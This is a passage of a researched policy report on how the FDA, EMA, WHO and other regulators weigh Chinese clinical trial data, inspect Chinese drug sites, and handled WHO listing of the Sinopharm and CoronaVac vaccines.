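The American rule, 21 CFR 314.106, allows the FDA to approve a drug on foreign data alone if three conditions hold. The data must apply to the US population and US medical practice, the investigators must be of recognised competence, and the FDA must be able to validate the data, by inspecting the site if it considers that necessary. The rule does not distinguish between countries.

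In the early 2020s, at least four applications for new drugs relied on main trials run only in China, according to Citeline's *US FDA's Foreign Data Policy Faces Its Greatest Test*. The best known was for sintilimab (brand name Tyvyt), an antibody from the Chinese company Innovent and its American partner Eli Lilly. The companies wanted to sell it for use with chemotherapy as a first treatment for a common type of lung cancer. They argued that their trial, designed for approval in China, followed E5.

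The FDA took the question to its outside advisers in February 2022, and they voted 14 to 1 that the companies should do a further trial. The objections were of three kinds:

- **Comparator.** The trial compared sintilimab plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone. American doctors were already adding Keytruda, a similar antibody that had been shown to prolong life, so the trial couldn't tell them whether to switch.
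- **Endpoint.** The main measure was how long patients lived without their cancer getting worse. Keytruda had evidence on how long they lived.
- **Population.** All of the patients were in China. The FDA said the trial failed to reflect the racial diversity of American patients, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Nixes Approvals Based Only on Foreign Data* reported.

The FDA then refused approval and recommended a multi-regional trial, and Lilly gave up its rights to the drug outside China, according to Clinical Trials Arena.

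The first two objections are scientific and would apply equally to a trial run entirely in the United States. The third is harder to judge. American and Chinese patients differ in their genes, earlier treatment and other illnesses, but evidence collected by Skerritt and colleagues suggests that antibodies seldom work differently in different ethnic groups. The FDA's decisions on other Chinese drugs give some idea of how much weight it gives to the trial population.

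| Drug | Disease | Main evidence | FDA decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zanubrutinib | A rare lymphoma that had returned or resisted treatment | A Chinese trial without a control group, and a smaller international one | Approved in 2019, subject to further evidence |
| Sintilimab | Common lung cancer | One trial, in China only | Refused in 2022 |
| Toripalimab | Nasopharyngeal cancer | A controlled trial in mainland China, Taiwan and Singapore | Approved in 2023 |
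| Tislelizumab | Cancer of the oesophagus | A controlled trial in several regions | Approved in 2025 for first-line use |

Most of the patients in the trials behind the zanubrutinib and toripalimab approvals were Asian, so a mostly Asian trial population didn't rule a drug out. Both drugs treated diseases for which American patients had few good options. Nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose, is also so rare in the United States that a large trial there would be hard to fill. FDA officials said at the sintilimab meeting that they might be flexible about such diseases but had no plans to change the regulation, according to Citeline's *For Cancer Drugs With China-Only Data, US FDA Leaves Door Open*. In April 2025 the agency approved another Chinese antibody for nasopharyngeal cancer, penpulimab, partly on a trial run exclusively in China. In practice, regulators in both countries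 ask for less local evidence when their own patients need the drug more.

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for Generating Clinical Evidence from Oncology Multiregional Clinical Development Programs* (2024) turned this approach into general advice. It says that a company relying on a single cancer trial should run it across several continents. If the cancer is common in the United States, each major region should supply an equal number of patients. If it is much rarer there, as squamous-cell cancer of the oesophagus is, the shares can follow the size of each region and how common the disease is. A trial mostly in one foreign region may still be acceptable if another main trial represents American patients. If three regions each supply a third of the patients, the formula above gives each an 86% chance of passing the consistency test. The advice isn't binding, but it puts the FDA in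 much the same position as the Asian regulators that ask for local patients.

### Ivonescimab

The most recent refusal, in November 2026, was of ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug developed by the Chinese company Akeso and licensed to Summit Therapeutics in the United States. Unlike sintilimab, it had an international trial, HARMONi, that included Western patients. The drug delayed the worsening of the disease, but the survival result narrowly missed statistical significance. The Chinese news agency 财联社 reported in *FDA发出CRL，依沃西单抗美国上市受阻，康方生物海外权益兑现添变数* (2026) that patients on the drug lived a median of 16.8 months, compared with 14.0 months for the others. The hazard ratio was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.01. With longer follow-up it was 0.76, both overall and among the Western patients, though the interval for the Western group was 0.52 to 1.10.

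Summit's announcement attributed the refusal to the lack of a significant survival benefit. According to Caixin's *解药｜拒批中国明星双抗在美上市* (2026), the FDA's full letter also showed that the agency had raised concerns about the trial's design as early as 2023, was worried about side effects, and recommended a new multi-centre trial. *Ivonescimab beat Keytruda by four months, weeks after an FDA rejection* (2026), from the newsletter Nexithon Technologies, reports that geography also counted against the drug. Even so, a missed survival endpoint would be a serious problem for a drug from any country. About two weeks later, Summit announced that ivonescimab had beaten Keytruda at delaying the progression of a different lung cancer, in a trial with about 60% of its patients in North America and Europe. Survival data from that trial are still immature.

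### Proposals to restrict Chinese data

Members of Congress have been pressing for rules based on where the data come from. On 29 April 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a report asking the FDA to stop considering data from sites in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea when companies apply to start human trials in the United States. Hogan Lovells' *House committee report signals limits on foreign clinical data* points out that the request appears only in the report, so it would have no legal force even if Congress passed the accompanying bill. The request also doesn't cover applications to sell a drug, such as the one for sintilimab.

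One of several reasons the committee gave is that American officials can't verify patient safety and independence from the state at Chinese sites, which is a concern about whether the data are reliable. Another is that fast Chinese trials attract American companies and may pass scientific know-how to an adversary. Better data or more inspections wouldn't resolve this second concern, because it would apply even if every Chinese result were accurate.

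Pressure grew in the summer after three deaths in gene therapy trials in China. In August John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked the FDA to restrict Chinese data unless the agency had inspected the trial site in the previous 12 months. FDA leaders responded in September with an article promising more foreign inspections and warning that poor access could make data unacceptable. They also wrote that the policy "is not a geopolitical statement about any particular country's scientific capacity" (quoted in Goodwin, *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data*, 2026).

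The administration has mostly used incentives to try to bring early trials back to the United States. In June the health department announced reforms to help them start faster (Gardner, 2026, *HHS, responding to China's rise, moves to fast-track early drug research*). The FDA has also proposed halving the application fee for drugs with an early trial anchored in the country after 1 October 2027. A separate proposal in October would limit American investment in Chinese biotechnology but exempt licensing deals (Barrie, 2026, *US targets Chinese biotech investment, but licensing deals remain exempt*). American companies could therefore still buy the rights to Chinese drugs, and would still want the FDA to accept the accompanying data.

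On 23 November Moolenaar's committee published 12 recommendations and called for a ban on data from Chinese military hospitals and from sites in Xinjiang. A ban on military hospitals might well affect drugs like tislelizumab, since one of its trial researchers works at such a hospital. IANS's *US House panel seeks curbs on Chinese drug-trial data* (2026) stresses that these are recommendations, and as of early December the FDA can still accept Chinese data under the existing rule. The committee says AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb, Lilly, Merck and Pfizer have already agreed not to start new trials at Chinese military hospitals, though they can still run trials elsewhere in China.

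## Checking that the data are true: drug inspections in China

A regulator can't tell from a new drug application whether somebody invented the results. Both the Chinese and the American rules on foreign data therefore let the regulator check the results against the original records, usually by sending inspectors to the hospitals that ran the trial and the factories that make the drug. American and European inspectors have often struggled to get into these sites in China.

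### Tracing a result back to its source

At a hospital, the inspector checks the results that the company submitted against the hospital's files. Training slides from University of Maryland CERSI, a research centre that works with the FDA, list further checks, including how the hospital enrolled patients, whether those patients signed consent forms, and what happened to the trial drug. If a hospital received 500 doses and recorded giving 400, it has to account for the other 100. Inspectors take the same approach outside the United States.

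At a factory, the inspector might start with a report that a batch was 99.6% pure. The inspector then asks for the raw file from the instrument that measured it and opens the audit trail, the software's automatic log of who ran, changed or deleted each test. If the log shows three earlier runs of the same sample with worse results, the laboratory may have repeated the test until it passed. The inspector can also compare the log with notebooks and weighing slips, or ask for a retained sample.

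Inspectors often find deleted or repeated runs, staff sharing one login, and results with no source record. Staff may share a login out of carelessness, but the audit trail then can't show who did what, so the inspector can't rule out fraud.

The FDA classifies each inspection as no action, voluntary action (the company fixes the problems itself) or official action. Official action can mean a public warning letter or an import alert, which allows border officials to hold a company's products without testing them. In fiscal year 2019, 13% of the FDA's drug inspections were classified as official action, according to *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

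The FDA can also refuse an application because of problems at a factory. Such problems were the only reason for its third refusal of a liver cancer treatment from the Chinese company Hengrui and its partner Elevar, according to Fierce Pharma's *How 2 FDA citations complicate Hengrui, Elevar’s push for liver cancer combo*. Six days after the date on the refusal letter, Elevar's parent company announced that the FDA had put the factory in the voluntary-action class.

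The FDA has no legal power to enter a Chinese factory, but it can keep the factory's products out of the United States. As RAPS reported, a 2012 law lets it ban the products of a company that delays, denies or limits an inspection. Some companies refuse anyway:

- The Shanghai Institute of Pharmaceutical Industry turned down an inspection that the FDA had scheduled for late 2018, as Brennan (2019), in *FDA Warns Chinese Drug Testing Facility for Refusing Inspection*, reported. It received a warning letter the following August.
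- Jiangsu Yew, which makes drug ingredients, refused Hungarian inspectors in June 2018 and so could not get a European certificate for its product, according to RAPS (2018).
- Tianjin Darentang, a maker of herbal medicines, let FDA inspectors in but gave them production records with the weights of the ingredients blacked out, according to RAPS (2024).
- Two Chinese ingredient makers recently received warning letters for refusing to send records, according to RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*.

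The threat of losing the American market works less well on hospitals because they have no exports to lose. If a hospital refuses an inspection, most of the harm falls on the drug company that relied on its data.

### Heparin

Heparin is a blood thinner that manufacturers extract mostly from pig intestines. In 2007 and 2008, some American patients who received it had severe reactions, and some died. Laboratories eventually found heparin from China contaminated with oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically altered form of a substance found in cartilage. According to *The effect of increasing the sulfation level of chondroitin sulfate*, the contaminant probably killed people by setting off a chain of reactions in the blood that releases bradykinin, a substance that widens blood vessels and so makes blood pressure drop sharply.

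The standard test missed the contaminant because it measured only how well a sample slowed clotting, which the contaminant also did. According to *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin*, the test relied on the assumption that any impurity would weaken the heparin and make it fail. Scientists found the contaminant with methods that reveal molecular structure, such as nuclear magnetic resonance.

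Somebody had added the contaminant deliberately. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* traced the adulteration to the first stages of production by comparing crude heparin with the finished drug. A laboratory at the end of the supply chain could have run the required test honestly and kept perfect records, and the heparin would still have passed. To catch the fraud, regulators needed either a better test or inspectors much further up the chain.

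The number of deaths is uncertain. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives 81 deaths and 785 reports of serious reactions, while *Tools for the Quality Control* puts the deaths in North America alone at more than 100. Many heparin patients are already seriously ill, so the total probably depends on which deaths investigators blame on the drug. In *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2014) say that millions of Americans probably received contaminated heparin.

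The FDA opened offices in China later in 2008, and then in India, Europe and Latin America. It made a few hundred foreign inspections a year before the crisis and more than 1,000 a year by 2016, according to the Investigative Reporting Workshop's *Concerns raised over FDA’s capacity to inspect overseas drug makers*. But GAO had found that the agency might never have inspected many of the foreign factories that supply the United States.

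### China audits its own industry

On 22 July 2015, China's regulator imposed a trial-data check on 1,622 pending applications. The industry came to call the check the "7.22 storm". *The appearance and increase in the quantity and proportion*, a study of payments to trial coordinators, describes the rules. A company that found a problem could withdraw its application. If it went ahead and government inspectors then found false data, the regulator would accept no applications from that company for three years. A hospital that committed fraud would lose its right to run trials.

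Companies withdrew most of the applications. The penalty made it sensible to withdraw even in doubtful cases, so the withdrawals don't mean that most of the data were false. A company with ten drugs under review and incomplete records for one of them would risk all ten by not withdrawing that one.

The campaign embarrassed the Chinese industry but probably made Chinese data easier for foreign regulators to accept. A foreign regulator can visit only a few trial sites, so it depends on the local regulator to deter fraud at the others. It also has to worry that the local regulator will protect domestic companies. In 2015 China's regulator publicly acted against those companies and did them considerable harm. However, the campaign's effect on foreign regulators is hard to separate from that of China's other reforms.

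Evidence that the trials themselves improved is weaker. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* credits the policy with making results more reliable, but its evidence is the number of small studies that companies stopped for commercial reasons or because of problems with the protocol. *Quality problems of clinical trials in China* collected 54 studies that reported faults in how trials were run, including faults in consent, data recording and sample handling.

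### Getting inspectors into China

The pandemic nearly stopped foreign inspections. GAO's figures for drug factories show that the recovery began later in China than in India:

| Fiscal year | China | India | All foreign countries | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 167 | 305 | 977 | 694 |
| 2020 | 30 | 155 | 374 | 376 |
| 2021 | 25 | 9 | 59 | 306 |
| 2022 | 17 | 83 | 276 | 487 |
| 2023 | 90 | 212 | 621 | 444 |

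China's travel restrictions explain much of the delay. They held up the application for tislelizumab, which the FDA approved 20 months after its target date, according to Pink Sheet's *Closed-Loop Inspections?*. By 2023, inspections were at 54% of their 2019 level in China, 70% in India and only 64% in the United States. Inspectors need no visa inside the United States, so the FDA's own shortage of staff must account for a large part of the fall.

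In June 2024, seven of the FDA's nine posts for drug investigators in China were vacant, as were four of seven in India. Staff worried about further lockdowns and arbitrary enforcement of China's security laws. But GAO had found nearly half the posts in the FDA's foreign offices vacant in 2016, before the pandemic. New investigators usually need two or three years of experience before they can inspect foreign factories alone, and the travel drives many of them away. One investigator spent 41 hours travelling to an inspection in China.

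China's government also decides who gets a visa. At one point the FDA had the money to post ten more drug inspectors in China but couldn't because their visas had not come through, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Inspection Growth In China Stymied By Visa Issues*. China needs similar access abroad, since its regulator inspects foreign factories that supply the Chinese market. Yang's *China's NMPA Targets Foreign Manufacturing Sites* describes how it did so remotely during the pandemic.

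China's broader anti-espionage law took effect in July 2023. Its wording is vague, so inspectors, who copy documents and take notes on how a factory works, could be accused of spying. *China tightens Counterespionage Law* reports that the authorities can stop suspects, including foreigners, from leaving the country. By August 2024, four German states had suspended routine inspections in China, according to The Pharma Letter's *Germany fears drug shortages due to new Chinese spying laws* (2024). German drug companies risked shortages if their Chinese suppliers' certificates expired, but Euronews (2024) reported that the industry supported cancelling the trips.

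Pharmaceutical Technology noted that China had not arrested any Western drug inspector for spying, though it had detained an executive of the Japanese drug company Astellas in 2023. The danger to inspectors may be small, but the inspections stopped. A public assurance from Beijing that the law doesn't apply to inspectors' work might have prevented this.

Chinese data laws create a similar uncertainty. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval, and a company may not know whether this covers drug inspectors. Separate 2019 rules on human genetic material and data derived from it require Chinese organisations to notify the authorities before sharing such data with foreigners, and some cases require a security review. A company can therefore have a genuine legal reason to withhold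 a record, which makes it harder for inspectors to recognise a bad excuse.

According to The FDA Group, the FDA disclosed in September 2026 that some foreign trial sites had turned its inspectors away and that others had asked them to sign agreements that restricted the inspection or endorsed unrelated geopolitical principles. The agency refuses to sign such agreements. It named no country, but in November the House Select Committee on the CCP announced that a site in China had been closed to the agency (*FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital*, 2026). The FDA has added trial inspectors to its China office, an official told BioSpace (*FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge*).

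### Surprise inspections

Foreign factories used to get up to 12 weeks' notice of an FDA inspection, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). That was enough time to clean up a laboratory or rewrite its records. The factory usually supplied the interpreter too, so the inspector relied on the company to translate its own staff's answers. The FDA has designed a trial of independent interpreters for China, but by May 2024 it had postponed the start.

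In March 2022 it began testing unannounced inspections in India and China, though "unannounced" could mean up to 72 hours' notice. By May 2024 it had started 94 of them in India but only 16 in China, where visas, Covid rules and the new security laws slowed the work. On 6 May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand the practice to foreign factories generally. Miller and Zeta, in *Investing in FDA’s Inspectional Enterprise*, give figures for its offices in the two countries:

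| FDA office | Inspections, fiscal 2025 | Unannounced | Inspections, fiscal 2026 (part of the year) | Unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 192 | 19% (about 36) | 114 | 61% (about 70) |
| India | 139 | 47% (about 65) | 76 | 87% (about 66) |

The FDA's China office had roughly doubled its number of unannounced inspections before the year ended. The India office had only matched its earlier number, and the unannounced share of its inspections rose because it had made far fewer announced ones. RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* reports that the total number of unannounced drug inspections in the two countries rose.

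The FDA justified the change partly by saying that it found deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, according to National Law Review. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since an agency that can make only limited foreign trips will tend to choose the riskier factories. Officials told reporters that staff cuts were making it harder to keep up. To save time, the FDA is now trying one-day inspections of US and foreign factories that an AI system rates as low-risk, according to The FDA Law Blog's *One Day at a Time* (2026). Inspectors can stay longer if they find a safety problem, but a single day leaves little time to trace results through an audit trail.

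### Using another regulator's inspectors

The United States and the European Union avoid some of this work by using each other's inspections. Under a mutual recognition agreement that the FDA began to apply in 2017, it can use a European report in place of its own routine inspection if it has judged that country's regulator capable. Each side can accept the other's findings about a factory but still makes its own decision on the drug. The FDA used about 100 reports on European factories in this way in fiscal 2019 and almost 200 in 2023. In fiscal 2025 it recognised 368 routine inspections in the EU and 24 in the UK, according to the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*. It still inspects some European factories itself, for example after a tip from a confidential informant.

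The FDA has no such agreement with China, and in fiscal 2025 it recognised no foreign regulator's inspections there. It had previously used some European inspectors' reports on factories in countries such as China and India. About 30 of these replaced its own inspections in fiscal 2021, but fewer than five did in 2023, because the Europeans were travelling less. When German inspectors do not travel, the FDA also loses a possible source of information.

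China's regulator formally applied in 2023 to join the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), in which more than 50 regulators align their standards for inspecting drug factories and train inspectors together. Membership would not oblige the FDA to accept Chinese inspections. Where it has no mutual recognition agreement, the FDA considers reports from PIC/S members case by case, alongside other information. Some reports are of little use, and one that the FDA received was only three pages long.

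A full agreement would require the FDA to trust Chinese inspectors to report problems with Chinese exporters. The 2015 campaign is some evidence that they would, but it concerned drugs for sale in China, where Chinese patients would have suffered from the fraud. Rivalry can't fully explain the lack of an agreement, since the FDA recognised no inspections in India either.

### Does the FDA single out China?

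The proposals in Congress and the drive to bring early trials back to the United States give Chinese companies some reason to suspect selective scrutiny, though FDA officials deny any protectionism. India is a useful comparison because it is also a major supplier of drugs to the United States but isn't a rival in the same way.

From 2019 to 2023, the FDA inspected drug factories 329 times in China and 764 times in India. Based on the number of factories in early 2024 (487 in China and 592 in India), that is about 0.7 inspections per factory in China and 1.3 in India. The difficulty of getting into China explains part of the gap, but India already had the higher rate in 2019, before the pandemic.

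In fiscal 2025, the FDA inspected 218 drug and medical device establishments in China and 217 in India. Only seven of the inspections in China were "for cause", meaning that a complaint or a specific suspicion prompted them, compared with 31 in India. A higher share of inspections in India are also unannounced. These figures give no sign that FDA inspectors single out China, although the agency may receive fewer complaints from there. They also don't show whether inspectors judge the same fault more harshly in one country than in the other.

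By contrast, Moolenaar's proposed 12-month inspection rule would apply to Chinese trial sites but not to Indian ones. Whether a Chinese company met it would depend partly on the FDA's staffing and on Beijing's willingness to issue visas to inspectors, neither of which bears on whether the company's data are true.

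## When a neutral body gives the verdict: WHO listing of Chinese vaccines

A regulator that won't rely on a rival's inspectors might still rely on an international body. In 2021 the World Health Organization assessed two Chinese Covid vaccines and listed both for emergency use, one from the state-owned company Sinopharm and the other, CoronaVac, from the Beijing company Sinovac. By the end of that year, the United States and the United Kingdom were admitting travellers who had received them, although neither country's drug regulator ever authorised either vaccine.

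### How emergency use listing works

WHO created the procedure in response to the Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016 and later revised it. It covers vaccines, medicines and diagnostic tests that don't yet have a full licence. WHO's *Emergency Use Listing Procedure* (2022) sets out the steps for a vaccine:

1. The manufacturer chooses to apply, and sends a copy of its letter to the national regulator that oversees the vaccine. It then files a dossier on manufacturing quality, laboratory studies and clinical trials, in the same ICH format that China adopted for drug applications.
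2. WHO's inspectors read existing inspection reports and, if necessary, visit the factories and trial sites.
3. A group of outside experts reviews the dossier. Its members send questions through WHO and have no direct contact with the company.
4. A second group weighs the benefits against the risks, and advises WHO whether to list the vaccine and on what conditions.
5. WHO decides and publishes a report. A listing usually lasts 12 months, and WHO can withdraw it sooner.

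The experts must declare their interests and may not take instructions from any government. But WHO still depends partly on the manufacturer's home regulator. It needs an agreement to share information with that regulator, and the agreement lets it rely on the regulator's assessment. For both Chinese vaccines, WHO also inspected the production sites. Mariângela Simão, a senior WHO official, said its teams visited Sinopharm's sites in January and February 2021, according to China Services Info. Travel restrictions were keeping most FDA inspectors out of China at the time.

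The standard for emergency listing is lower than for a licence. WHO's *Emergency Use Listing Procedure for vaccines* requires data showing "a reasonable likelihood" that the vaccine's quality, safety and effectiveness are acceptable and that its benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks. The manufacturer has to finish its trials and later apply for prequalification, WHO's fuller assessment of licensed products.

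COVAX, the UN-backed programme that supplied vaccines to poorer countries, could take only vaccines that WHO had listed. A listing has no other automatic effect. National regulators can use it to speed up their own approval, but it doesn't bind them.

### The evidence for the two vaccines

WHO listed the Sinopharm vaccine on 7 May 2021 and CoronaVac on 1 June. Before the first listing, Sinopharm had published very little beyond its efficacy figures, as AP's *WHO panel OKs emergency use of China's Sinopharm vaccine* (2021) noted. WHO's reviewers had access to data that outside scientists couldn't check.

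The main evidence for the Sinopharm vaccine was a trial in the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Egypt and Jordan. It compared two Sinopharm vaccines, one developed in Beijing and one in Wuhan, with a placebo. The analysis of the Beijing vaccine, the one that WHO listed, covered 13,765 people in each group. There were 21 cases of symptomatic Covid among the vaccinated and 95 in the placebo group, a reduction of about 78%. CoronaVac went through three smaller efficacy trials:

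| Vaccine and place | Cases, vaccine group | Cases, placebo group | Efficacy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinopharm, four countries | 21 of 13,765 | 95 of 13,765 | 78% (65–86%) |
| CoronaVac, Brazil | 85 of 4,953 | 168 of 4,870 | 51% (36–62%) |
| CoronaVac, Turkey | 9 of 6,659 | 32 of 3,471 | 84% (65–92%) |
| CoronaVac, Indonesia | 7 of 798 | 18 of 804 | 65% (20–85%) |

The first row comes from WHO's *Evidence Assessment* (2021) for Sinopharm and the others from its *Evidence Assessment* (2021) for CoronaVac. The three CoronaVac trials defined a case differently, so their results aren't directly comparable. The Brazilian trial also enrolled only health workers who treated Covid patients. About 6% of its placebo cases were serious enough for hospital, against 19% in Turkey, which suggests the Brazilian trial counted more mild illness. WHO's public statement used the Brazilian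 figure of 51%, the lowest of the three. None of the vaccinated people in the Brazilian analysis needed hospital treatment, compared with ten who received the placebo.

The evidence for both vaccines had a serious gap for older people. The Sinopharm analysis included only 209 vaccinated people aged 60 or over and 206 in the placebo group, with no cases in either. At the overall placebo rate, 209 people would have had only 1.4 cases on average, so even with a useless vaccine there was about a one in four chance of seeing no cases in the vaccinated group. In Brazil, two of the 212 older people given CoronaVac fell ill, against four of the 207 given the placebo. The confidence interval for efficacy ran from −167% to 91%.

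Safety data on older people were also limited. Only 546 had received the Sinopharm vaccine in trials. None had a serious adverse event, but a sample of that size can't rule out one that affects up to about 1 in 180 people. WHO's advisers on immunisation policy therefore had "very low confidence" in the evidence that the risk was low for this group, Reuters (2021) reported shortly before the listing. Jin Dong-yan of the University of Hong Kong told the South China Morning Post that nobody had found a high rate of side effects in older people, but the data to exclude one were missing.

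Data from vaccination campaigns filled part of the gap. Researchers in Bahrain compared vaccination rates among people who tested positive and those who tested negative, and estimated that the Sinopharm vaccine was 91% effective in those aged 60 or over. A study of 10.5 million people in Chile found CoronaVac 67% effective against symptomatic illness, and WHO's advisers considered that it had also shown protection in older people. Neither study assigned people to the vaccine at random, so differences in behaviour or exposure may have affected the results.

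WHO's two decisions on the Sinopharm vaccine differed on age. The listing covered people aged 18 to 59, according to *Sinopharm/BIBP COVID-19 vaccine*, a page from PAHO, WHO's regional organisation for the Americas. But WHO's policy recommendation set no upper age limit. A government could therefore cite WHO either to withhold the vaccine from older people or to offer it to them. WHO's advisers received further trial data on older people only in January 2022.

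### The European review of CoronaVac

EMA, the EU's medicines agency, started its own *rolling review* of CoronaVac on 4 May 2021, four weeks before the WHO listing. In a rolling review, the agency examines results as they come in, and the company applies for authorisation once there are enough. The European applicant was Life'On, and the vaccine would have to meet the usual EU standards (EMA, 2021).

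The review made little visible progress. Reuters reported that Marco Cavaleri, EMA's head of vaccines strategy, said the agency needed more data on both CoronaVac and Russia's Sputnik V before it could continue. EMA (2021) still listed CoronaVac as under evaluation on 21 December. EMA's *COVID-19 medicines* lists no Chinese vaccine as authorised. EMA's *Withdrawn applications and products* doesn't list CoronaVac either, and the only vaccine it lists as withdrawn from rolling review is one from the German company CureVac. The review seems to have lapsed without EMA approving or refusing the vaccine.

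### Recognition at the border

Admitting a vaccinated traveller is a much smaller decision than approving a vaccine. The traveller has already had the injection, so the host country doesn't expose anyone to side effects, and it can still ask for a negative test.

The evidence was also less suited to this decision. A border official mainly needs to know whether vaccinated people are less likely to bring in the virus, but the main trials measured symptomatic illness. A study of health workers in Manaus, Brazil, estimated that at least one dose of CoronaVac was 35% effective against infection without symptoms, with an interval from −7% to 61%. The interval includes zero, so it is unclear whether the vaccine prevented such infections at all.

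European countries reached different answers. In May 2021 the EU's member governments agreed that states should in principle admit travellers with EU-authorised vaccines and "could" admit those with WHO-listed ones. Under the agreed text, the Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation amending Council Recommendation (EU) 2020/912 on the temporary restriction* (2021), states were also to consider whether the other country admitted European travellers, so the decision involved bargaining as well as health.

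| Country | Rule for travellers with Chinese vaccines, 2021 to early 2022 |
|---|---|
| Spain | Accepted any vaccine approved by EMA or listed by WHO |
| Greece | Accepted Sinovac and Sinopharm, and also Sputnik V, which WHO had not listed |
| Estonia | Accepted vaccines recognised in the country of departure |
| Germany | Accepted only EU-licensed vaccines and their foreign equivalents |
| France | Required a Pfizer-BioNTech or Moderna booster after Sinovac |

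The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2021), Germany's vaccine regulator, described the German rule, and DW reported the Greek one. CodeBlue (2021) described the Spanish and Estonian rules, and The Connexion's *EU countries should accept travellers with WHO-approved vaccines* described the French one.

In February 2022 the EU changed its travel guidance from saying member states "could" admit people who had received WHO-listed vaccines to saying they "should". The final draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Recommendation amending Council Recommendation (EU) 2020/912* (2022), still let states require a negative test, quarantine or a dose of an EU-authorised vaccine. It justified the change as making travel easier and the rules more predictable, and cited no new evidence about the Chinese vaccines.

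From 8 November 2021, the United States required most foreign visitors arriving by air to be vaccinated. *Amended Order Implementing Presidential Proclamation on Advancing the Safe Resumption of Global* (2021), from the US public health agency, CDC, accepted any vaccine that the FDA had authorised or WHO had listed. For this purpose, the United States treated a WHO listing as equal to authorisation by its own regulator.

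Sinopharm's Wuhan vaccine shows how much depended on WHO listing. In the same four-country trial, its efficacy was 73%, with an interval from 58% to 82%, according to *A Comprehensive Review on the Current Vaccines and Their Efficacies*. This overlaps heavily with the Beijing vaccine's result. But WHO had not listed the Wuhan vaccine, so it didn't count for entry to the United States, as Law and Border's *COVID Vaccination Requirements for Nonimmigrants* explained to visa applicants. Both vaccines came from the same Chinese state company, so its nationality can't explain why they were treated differently.

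The United Kingdom followed on 22 November. The government's *Travel update* (2021) added Sinopharm's Beijing vaccine, CoronaVac and the Indian vaccine Covaxin to the vaccines accepted for travellers to England. A ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2021) gave two reasons: WHO's experts had reviewed the data, and the United States and several European countries already recognised WHO's list. The second reason suggests that acceptance spread partly by imitation. Wales made the same change, though its health minister, Morgan (2021), called it "not without risk". She said a separate Welsh policy would be difficult because most international travellers to Wales arrive through England.

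### The BioNTech vaccine in China

China also declined to adopt WHO's listing of the vaccine from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech. WHO had listed it before either Chinese vaccine, and the EU had authorised it in December 2020. BioNTech's Chinese partner, Fosun Pharma, applied for approval, but China's regulator never approved the vaccine for the general population of the mainland.

China's regulator could have used its rules on foreign data to ask for more evidence on Chinese patients. By February 2021 it had also authorised Sinopharm's vaccine and CoronaVac, so it could argue that China had no urgent need for an imported one. EMA was in a similar position when it began reviewing CoronaVac, because the EU already had four authorised vaccines.

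### Why the regulators didn't follow WHO

There are four common explanations, and none of them fits both cases well.

| Explanation | What it predicts | CoronaVac in the EU | BioNTech in mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or late data | The regulator asks for more data before it decides | Good fit | Poor fit, since the EU had found the data sufficient |
| No commercial application | The regulator makes no decision | Good fit | Ruled out, since Fosun had applied |
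| Different thresholds | The same data satisfy one authority but not another | Plausible, but EMA never gave a verdict | Possible, if the regulator wanted more Chinese data |
| Vaccine diplomacy | Decisions follow prestige, trade or alliances | Weak fit | Good fit, but without direct evidence |

In Europe, the first two explanations are hard to separate. Shine's *EU regulators start review of China's Sinovac vaccine* reported in May 2021 that nobody had yet applied for marketing authorisation, and there is no sign that anyone did later. A company without the data EMA wants has little reason to apply. Any applicant also had fewer customers to gain as time passed, because 78% of EU adults were fully vaccinated by December.

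EMA may have had a political motive, but a slow review is poor evidence of one. EMA was already reviewing the American vaccine Novavax when it began reviewing CoronaVac, and it did not authorise Novavax until 20 December. CureVac, a European company, had withdrawn from review two months earlier. The travel rules are also hard to explain by alliances alone, since the United States recognised the Chinese vaccines while France was still asking for a booster.

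Diplomacy better explains China's behaviour. Chinese state media treated the Sinopharm listing as a national achievement. *WHO approves emergency use of China's Sinopharm COVID-19 vaccine* (Zhang and Leng, 2021), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quoted observers who called Chinese vaccines "global public goods". A government that promotes its own vaccines abroad might not want to import a foreign one. But a wish to protect domestic manufacturers or a strict demand for local data would lead to the same decision.

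WHO's advisers recorded low confidence in some of the Chinese data, and WHO's listing of the Sinopharm vaccine stopped at age 59. So although one might suspect political influence because China is a WHO member state, there is some evidence that WHO did not simply approve whatever China submitted.

### Whose decisions changed

The listing changed what COVAX could buy, because neither vaccine was eligible without it. It also changed who could enter the United States and the United Kingdom, and gave European states a common list they could choose to use.

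The effect of WHO listing on national regulators is less certain. By October 2021, WHO had shared more than 400 assessment reports on Covid vaccines with over 100 countries to help them approve vaccines faster, according to slides by Rodriguez (2021). Some regulators with few staff probably relied on these reports. But before WHO listed the two vaccines, 45 countries and territories had already authorised Sinopharm's and 32 had authorised CoronaVac, so listing can't have prompted those decisions.

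The FDA, EMA and China's regulator all had the staff to assess vaccines themselves, and their governments had other vaccines to use. WHO's verdict led none of them to approve a rival's vaccine. The American and British governments accepted the verdict only for people already vaccinated elsewhere.

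## Peer review without power to compel: nuclear safety missions to China

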